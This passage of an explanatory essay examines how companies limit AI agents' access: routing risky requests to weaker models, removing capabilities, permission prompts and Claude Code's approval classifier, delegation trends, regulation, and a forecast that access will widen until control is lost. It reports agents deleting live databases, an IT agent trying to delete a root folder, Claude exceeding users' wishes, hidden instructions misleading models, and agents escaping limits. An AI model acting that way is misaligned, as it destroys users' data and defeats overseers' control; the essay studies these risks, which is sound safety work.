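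Narrow systems are also inconvenient when the work varies. A company that needs forecasting, negotiation and bookkeeping would have to connect several of them, and it might well use a general-purpose agent to do so. The limits on the combined system would then depend on what that agent could do.

#### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Many tasks don't need the best available model, so a company can use a weaker one for routine work. It can also switch to a weaker model when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic switches from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when its classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, and reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. According to SecurityWeek, requests that trigger the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 also go to Opus 4.8.

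Sending requests that a classifier flags as dangerous to a weaker model keeps the stronger model available for everything else, and nobody has to decide in advance which knowledge to delete. But the stronger model keeps its skills, so the limit works only when the classifier detects the dangerous requests. Someone might also split a dangerous project into requests that each look harmless. A company that uses only the weaker model avoids both problems but gets worse results on difficult work.

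A weaker model can do less harm on purpose but may do more by mistake. Hidden instructions misled GPT-4o far more often than the newer Claude Sonnet 4, and a small Qwen model was much more likely than Claude Sonnet 4.6 to use riskier tools when safer ones failed. In the warehouse, a forged email is a more likely threat than a sophisticated plot by the model, so a weaker model with the same mailbox and payment account could be more dangerous. Giving the weaker model narrower permissions as well would make more sense.

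### When access restores an ability

An agent that lacks some knowledge may be able to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the summaries this way, so it complemented filtering, but no defence worked when the researchers combined supplied text with retraining.

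Suppose the warehouse company chose a model that had never read anything about ammonia refrigeration, so that the agent wouldn't know how to cause a leak. The agent may still find the cooling system's manual if it has a web browser, or it could ask another AI model if it can send questions to one. The missing knowledge narrows the agent's actual scope only while the agent has no way to get it, so the company still has to limit the agent's search tools, documents and connections to other models.

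How much of a removed ability a model can recover by searching depends on the task. One page can supply a missing fact, but a skill such as diagnosing a fault may take a lot of practice. Rathi and Radford argue that a model working from unfamiliar material would have to reason about it at length, which would give monitoring software more to examine. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a person could usually find it without the model. Their point offers some reassurance about people who want to misuse a model, but not about an agent that is itself looking for a way round its limits.

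Removing abilities can also make restrictions more reliable. A model with no skill at finding flaws in software is less likely to break out of an isolated environment. This may be the best use of removal for agents, because the weakest premise in the argument for restrictions is that they will hold. A developer might reasonably remove hacking skills from an agent that orders peas even if nobody expected it to attack anything.

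### Useful skills, overlapping skills and incomplete removal

Removing dangerous knowledge is a problem when that knowledge is also valuable, as it often is. Virologists need to know how viruses spread to make vaccines, and security teams have to find flaws before they can repair them. With removable modules, a developer could supply a full version of the model to people with a legitimate need. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could also train the missing material back into a filtered model fairly cheaply for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues propose leaving the knowledge out and giving those users access to a suitable database. All three approaches require someone to decide whom to trust, and a trusted user may still misuse the model or lose control of an account.

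The objection that useful and harmful abilities overlap is harder to answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of machine unlearning, argues that losing some useful abilities follows from the definition of unlearning. A model that has truly unlearned some data should be indistinguishable from one that never saw them, so it must also lose any useful skill that came from those data. A method that preserves such a skill may still be valuable, but under the paper's definition it would count as suppression or editing rather than unlearning.

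Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 is a general-purpose model without specific training for cyber tasks, and attributes its skill in them to general improvement. SecurityWeek reports that it finds software flaws at close to the rate of Claude Mythos 5, a model with much stronger cyber abilities, but is considerably worse at turning those flaws into working attacks. Avoiding cyber training may have limited its ability to build attacks, which is the more dangerous skill, but the model still learned to find flaws, probably because this relies on the same understanding of code as ordinary programming.

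Anthropic had tried a more direct approach with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model was more capable overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but had similar cyber abilities. The experiment may have kept those abilities from improving with the rest, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed without a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the ordinary way for comparison.

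Removal may also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Shilov and colleagues note that one filter for hazardous biology missed 2% of the relevant documents, although it also discarded a lot of useful text (only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous). Small amounts of remaining text can still teach a model something. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, but some contained scraps of French, and the model learned basic French from them. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering noticeably less effective.

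Rathi and Radford found that stricter filtering could compensate for a poor classifier, though it made the model somewhat worse at other subjects. Filtering also removed abilities more effectively in larger models, which is encouraging, but the models tested had at most a few billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Such a model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from neighbouring subjects.

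Tests can't fully establish that an ability is gone, since a failed attempt to bring it out shows only that that attempt failed. O'Brien and colleagues accept that stronger attacks would probably recover more from their models than their own attacks did. The warehouse company would be unwise to connect the valve even if it were told that its model knows nothing about ammonia systems.

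## What limits cost, and the pressure to relax them

Leaving the ammonia valve disconnected hardly affects the warehouse company, because nobody needs to open it to buy peas. Other limits get in the way of useful work. If the agent can email only thirty suppliers and they all run out of peas in the same week, somebody has to find another supplier and add its address, or the halls stay half empty. After a few such weeks, the manager may well let the agent email anyone. That would let the agent email the night watchman again, even though the change would look like a minor convenience.

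### What developers give up

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams about the agents they were building, most often for customer support, IT and corporate services. Each interview lasted about an hour. The developers ranked five risks to their product, then chose one that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, consequences and the team's controls. The table shows how many developers described each of the main controls on what an agent does.

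| Control | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Checking the agent's actions and results | 14 |
| Filtering the data that goes in and out | 11 |
| Access control | 9 |
| Fewer or narrower tools | 8 |
| Human approval | 7 |
| Easier or narrower goals | 5 |

Some of the eight who limited tools also made actions reversible, but Lee and colleagues do not say how many. One developer wanted to be able to undo whatever the agent did, but acknowledged that some agents' actions cannot be undone.

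The counts probably understate how common these controls are. Each developer mapped only one risk, so the 26 who did not mention access control may still have used it. But all 35 worked for one large company and had experience reducing risks, so they were probably more careful than most developers.

Twelve developers described a trade-off between controls and the agent's performance. One said that an agent becomes less valuable the more the team limits its tools. Twenty-two mentioned the extra engineering work, which continues after launch because attackers keep finding new tricks. Ten mentioned competing business priorities, and nine mentioned a lack of time. Some teams may therefore leave out a limit that would hardly affect the product because nobody has time to build and maintain it.

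The easiest control to add is an instruction in the agent's prompt, and the developers typically relied on these to define what their agents should not do. Eight of them worried that the agent would break these rules. One developer said "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". At another developer's company, the security team had caught an IT agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine.

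### Tasks that suit a narrow scope

How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on how varied the work is. Reid and colleagues advise organisations whose agents deal with unknown outsiders, some of which may be other companies' agents. The first option in their framework is to lock down the agent's operating scope, which they recommend for straightforward tasks that need slightly more flexibility than ordinary software can offer, such as helping customers choose from a catalogue, turning insurance claims into structured data, or handling refund disputes.

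Suppose a shop's agent can refund up to 50 euros on orders in the shop's own database and must pass larger claims to a person. If 95 of every 100 claims fall within the limit, a person handles the other five. An office assistant that books travel on Monday and reconciles invoices on Tuesday is much harder to restrict, because nobody knows in advance what its next task will need. The warehouse agent is somewhere between these two. It can reorder peas from known suppliers with narrow permissions, but finding new suppliers requires broader ones, so the company could give that job to a person or to a separate agent without a payment account.

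Besides narrow tools and goals, Reid and colleagues recommend "containment testing", in which human testers stand in for the model and try to break out of its limits. This measures the agent's actual scope more directly than watching the model, because a well-behaved model may never try the weak points. The result depends on the testers' skill, and a later model may find a way out that they missed.

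The second option in the framework is to keep an agent general and rely on shared systems for checking other agents' identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues consider these systems largely immature. For now, a company that wants its agent to deal freely with agents it doesn't know mostly has to accept the risk.

### Approving without looking

Many products avoid choosing between access and safety by giving the agent broad access and asking a person to approve its actions. This works only if the person reads the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, and an attentive user would approve those too, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

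An experiment described in the same article provides better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes do not explain why attention fell.

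Many users also switch the requests off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do nearly anything that a direct command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A company that relies on its staff to approve each action may therefore have agents that can do almost as much as they could with no approval step.

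People engage more with some kinds of request. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often reject it because they want a different design rather than because they noticed a danger, but they at least seem to read it.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a language model, called a classifier, takes over most approvals by judging whether an action is acceptable. This mode became the default in August for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps.

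The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

The classifier was less reliable on mistakes Claude had actually made. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an early version on 52 actions, taken from employees' sessions, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

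The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and Claude might overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to infer what the user has authorised from a few typed sentences, and it sometimes infers broader permission than the user gave.

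Auto mode can relax or tighten the limits, depending on what a user did before. It is stricter than bypassing all checks, and it ignores rules broad enough to allow any program. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually examines every command. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode is also commercially attractive. Its users on team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes than others. These users chose to adopt it and may already have been more productive, so the figure doesn't show how much auto mode contributed. Even so, the figure is likely to make managers reluctant to bring back the old prompts.

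### How much people delegate, and to which agents

Users tend to give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. This suggests that users' habits changed as well as the models' abilities.

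Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that users move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be a sensible use of attention when mistakes happen slowly or can be undone. But an agent deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds, too fast for a watching user to stop it.

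Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Humans were involved in 67% of actions in difficult work, compared with 87% in the simplest tasks.

The 0.8% is much lower than the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi provisionally classed as irreversible. The two studies used different definitions, and agents probably also use harmless tools far more often. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's sample, and editing a file is usually easy to undo. Anthropic could see only single actions, so it would have missed harm from a combination of them.

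Even a small share of irreversible actions can add up, since an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight of them. A person could properly review eight requests a day, but hardly a thousand. If software could reliably identify the irreversible actions, companies could require approval only for those, and reviewers might pay more attention to each request. But identifying them is difficult because actions that seem only to read data can also leak it.

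Other agents give people fewer chances to intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documentation for 30 widely used agents and graded their autonomy from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user only observes. Most of the five agents that operate a web browser reached level 4 or 5, and two of the five offered no easy way to steer them once a task had started. Business agents are often at level 1 or 2 while someone designs them, then at levels 3 to 5 once they run, when an incoming email or a database change can start them with nobody present.

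Only nine of the 30 agents had documented isolation, and nine had no documented guardrails. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so some may have protections that their makers never described. But customers choosing between them can rely only on what is documented.

### Who can set the limits

No single company controls everything that determines an agent's scope. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing agent risks that accompanies the second *Singapore Consensus*, divide the work of enforcing least privilege among agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms. The developer of the underlying model also has some influence through the abilities and tendencies it trains into the model.

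| Party | Limits it can set | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Which skills the model has and which requests it refuses | Leaving out hacking skills |
| Agent developer | Permissions for each task, checks before each tool call, caps on the number of calls | A tool that accepts only −20 to −16 °C |
| Deployer | Accounts, spending limits, actions that need fresh approval | The 5,000-euro daily limit |
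| Cloud provider | Isolated machines with restricted files and network | A server that can reach only the order system and the suppliers' mail |

Some companies fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, writes the surrounding software and runs it on its own virtual computers, so it can set most of the limits itself. HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure them. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee how every customer will use an agent, and that customers cannot inspect the model.

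When responsibility is divided like this, each party can assume that another has dealt with a risk. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers said they had limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or that they considered outside their own job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's owners did not treat as a priority, so the team had to work around it.

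Most of the work of limiting an open-source agent falls to the deployer, because the developers don't control where people run it. Huawei's cloud division warned that OpenClaw runs directly on a user's machine with that user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent also controls the machine. It advised deployers to isolate the agent and not to save time by granting all permissions with one click. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude that rules should subject deployers to as much scrutiny as developers.

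### What official texts ask for

Governments broadly agree on least privilege. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to enforce those limits through authentication and authorisation. Singapore's cybersecurity agency gives similar advice in a draft. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre have suggested graded levels of trust for tool-using agents, depending on how an organisation has set them up.

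China's industry ministry goes further in one respect, recommending that deployers enforce least privilege and not let agents use administrator accounts, which can change almost anything on a computer. In May 2026 the ministry joined China's internet regulator and its economic planning agency in issuing broader guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) links these guidelines to "AI plus", a national campaign to spread AI through the economy. The guidelines therefore encourage companies to use more agents and to do so in an orderly way.

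Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that least privilege was "not yet an enforceable regulation", and this still seems to have been true in early December. NIST's guidance is voluntary. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) calls the Chinese guidelines "rules" in a headline but translates their title as "Implementation Opinions", which usually set policy without creating penalties of their own.

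The EU's AI Act is binding, but it does not specifically require least privilege. It requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, which a provider could do partly by narrowing an agent's permissions. Buying frozen peas is probably not a high-risk use. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

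The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, already requires something close to least privilege for personal data. By default, companies may process only the personal data necessary for each purpose, and the rule explicitly covers who can access them. If an agent could read every customer's record to answer a question about one delivery, its owner might be breaking this rule. The regulation doesn't cover harm that involves no personal data, such as an agent letting frozen food thaw.

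*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, describes a draft code for the behaviour of Microsoft's own models. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. If the training works, models will be less likely to try to get around obstacles, but their access will not change.

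### The forecast that access will keep widening

Stix and colleagues recommend narrow access for the present but predict that it will not last. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems keep getting more capable.
2. More capable systems are worth more when they have wider access, so companies and governments that compete with one another gradually grant it.
3. Society therefore reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong.
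4. Sooner or later something does go wrong, either because a system has goals its developers did not intend or because of a plain malfunction.

They say the third step could also happen if a system gets around its limits by itself. Either way, they think it highly likely that society will face a threat of losing control at some point, but they give no probabilities or dates.

The second step has some support. Claude Code's users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, and Anthropic has changed the default in the same direction. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic used the pay for similar freelance jobs to estimate that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over the period. Reid and colleagues add that arrangements without a person in the loop may prevail because they are faster and more efficient, and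 that each handover looks reasonable when a company makes it.

Most of this evidence, however, is about autonomy in software engineering. A programmer who stops approving edits within one project folder gives the agent more autonomy but no new access. Letting an agent control a power station would be a much larger step. The usage figures show that convenience leads people to supervise agents less within months, but they provide little evidence about whether operators of dangerous equipment will do the same.

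The fourth step depends on how the risk changes over time. To use invented figures, if a state of vulnerability carried a 1% chance of disaster each year, the total chance would be about 40% after 50 years and 63% after 100, and it would approach certainty. But if better safeguards halved the yearly chance every ten years, the total would never exceed about 18%. "Eventually" is therefore justified only if safeguards stop improving, or improve more slowly than the danger grows.

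A malfunction would also have to be the right kind to cause a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues give the example of early language models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp". Faults like this will certainly recur, but very few would be catastrophic, even in a system with wide access. The argument is stronger for unintended goals, since an agent pursuing one may deliberately use whatever access it has.

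Stix and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable. They recommend holding any such system in permanent "suspension" through testing, monitoring, emergency plans and limits on what it can affect. The forecast is therefore best understood as a warning that today's narrow permissions will need constant upkeep, and it is fairly convincing as a warning.

### Reasons to keep limits tight

Some limits make an agent more useful. If an agent can't reach anything important, nobody needs to approve each thing it does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that isolating Claude Code's commands from other files and from unapproved websites reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Developers who want fewer interruptions therefore have a reason of their own to accept tighter limits.

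Isolation works best when the task fits inside the boundary. Anthropic calls it "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new ability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the machine break the isolation. A frustrated user may switch it off. The boundary may also be narrower than users think. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in isolation covers the commands it runs, while its file tools and any connected tool servers run directly on the user's machine.

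Security failures also push companies to tighten access, as Replit promised to do after its agent deleted a customer's live database. OpenClaw's sudden popularity in early 2026 prompted warnings from Chinese cloud companies and industry bodies within months. Twelve of the IBM developers ranked risks partly by how badly the agent could fail in production, and 11 by the consequences of breaking regulations. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say doubts about agents' reliability and security are a barrier to adoption, so a company that can show its limits on agents work may sell more.

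However, companies learn this way only from failures they survive, and they tend to fix whatever just went wrong. After an agent deletes a database, a company may protect its databases but not restrict the agent's ability to email a watchman until such an email leads somebody to leave the doors open.

Legal liability could make companies act earlier. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects courts to ask increasingly whether an organisation gave its agents "too much power, too little supervision and too few technical constraints". This prediction fits a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If courts treat agents the same way, a record of unnecessary permissions could become evidence of negligence.

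Insurers could add to this pressure by requiring companies that use agents to set spending caps or keep separate backups. When ransomware claims rose around 2020, many insurers began to require extra login checks before they would sell cover against cyberattacks. There is little evidence yet that they are setting similar conditions for agents, and in late 2025 some American insurers instead asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A company without cover has to pay for its agent's mistakes itself, which is also a reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow.

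Liability and insurance create less pressure to keep limits as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth 100 million euros could cause 10 billion euros of damage through its agent. It would go bankrupt after paying 1% of the bill, so it has little financial reason to care about the other 99%. An insurer would have the same problem if thousands of its customers ran the same model and the model failed for all of them at once. Liability and insurance are therefore more likely to keep a spending limit in place than to keep an agent away from a power grid.
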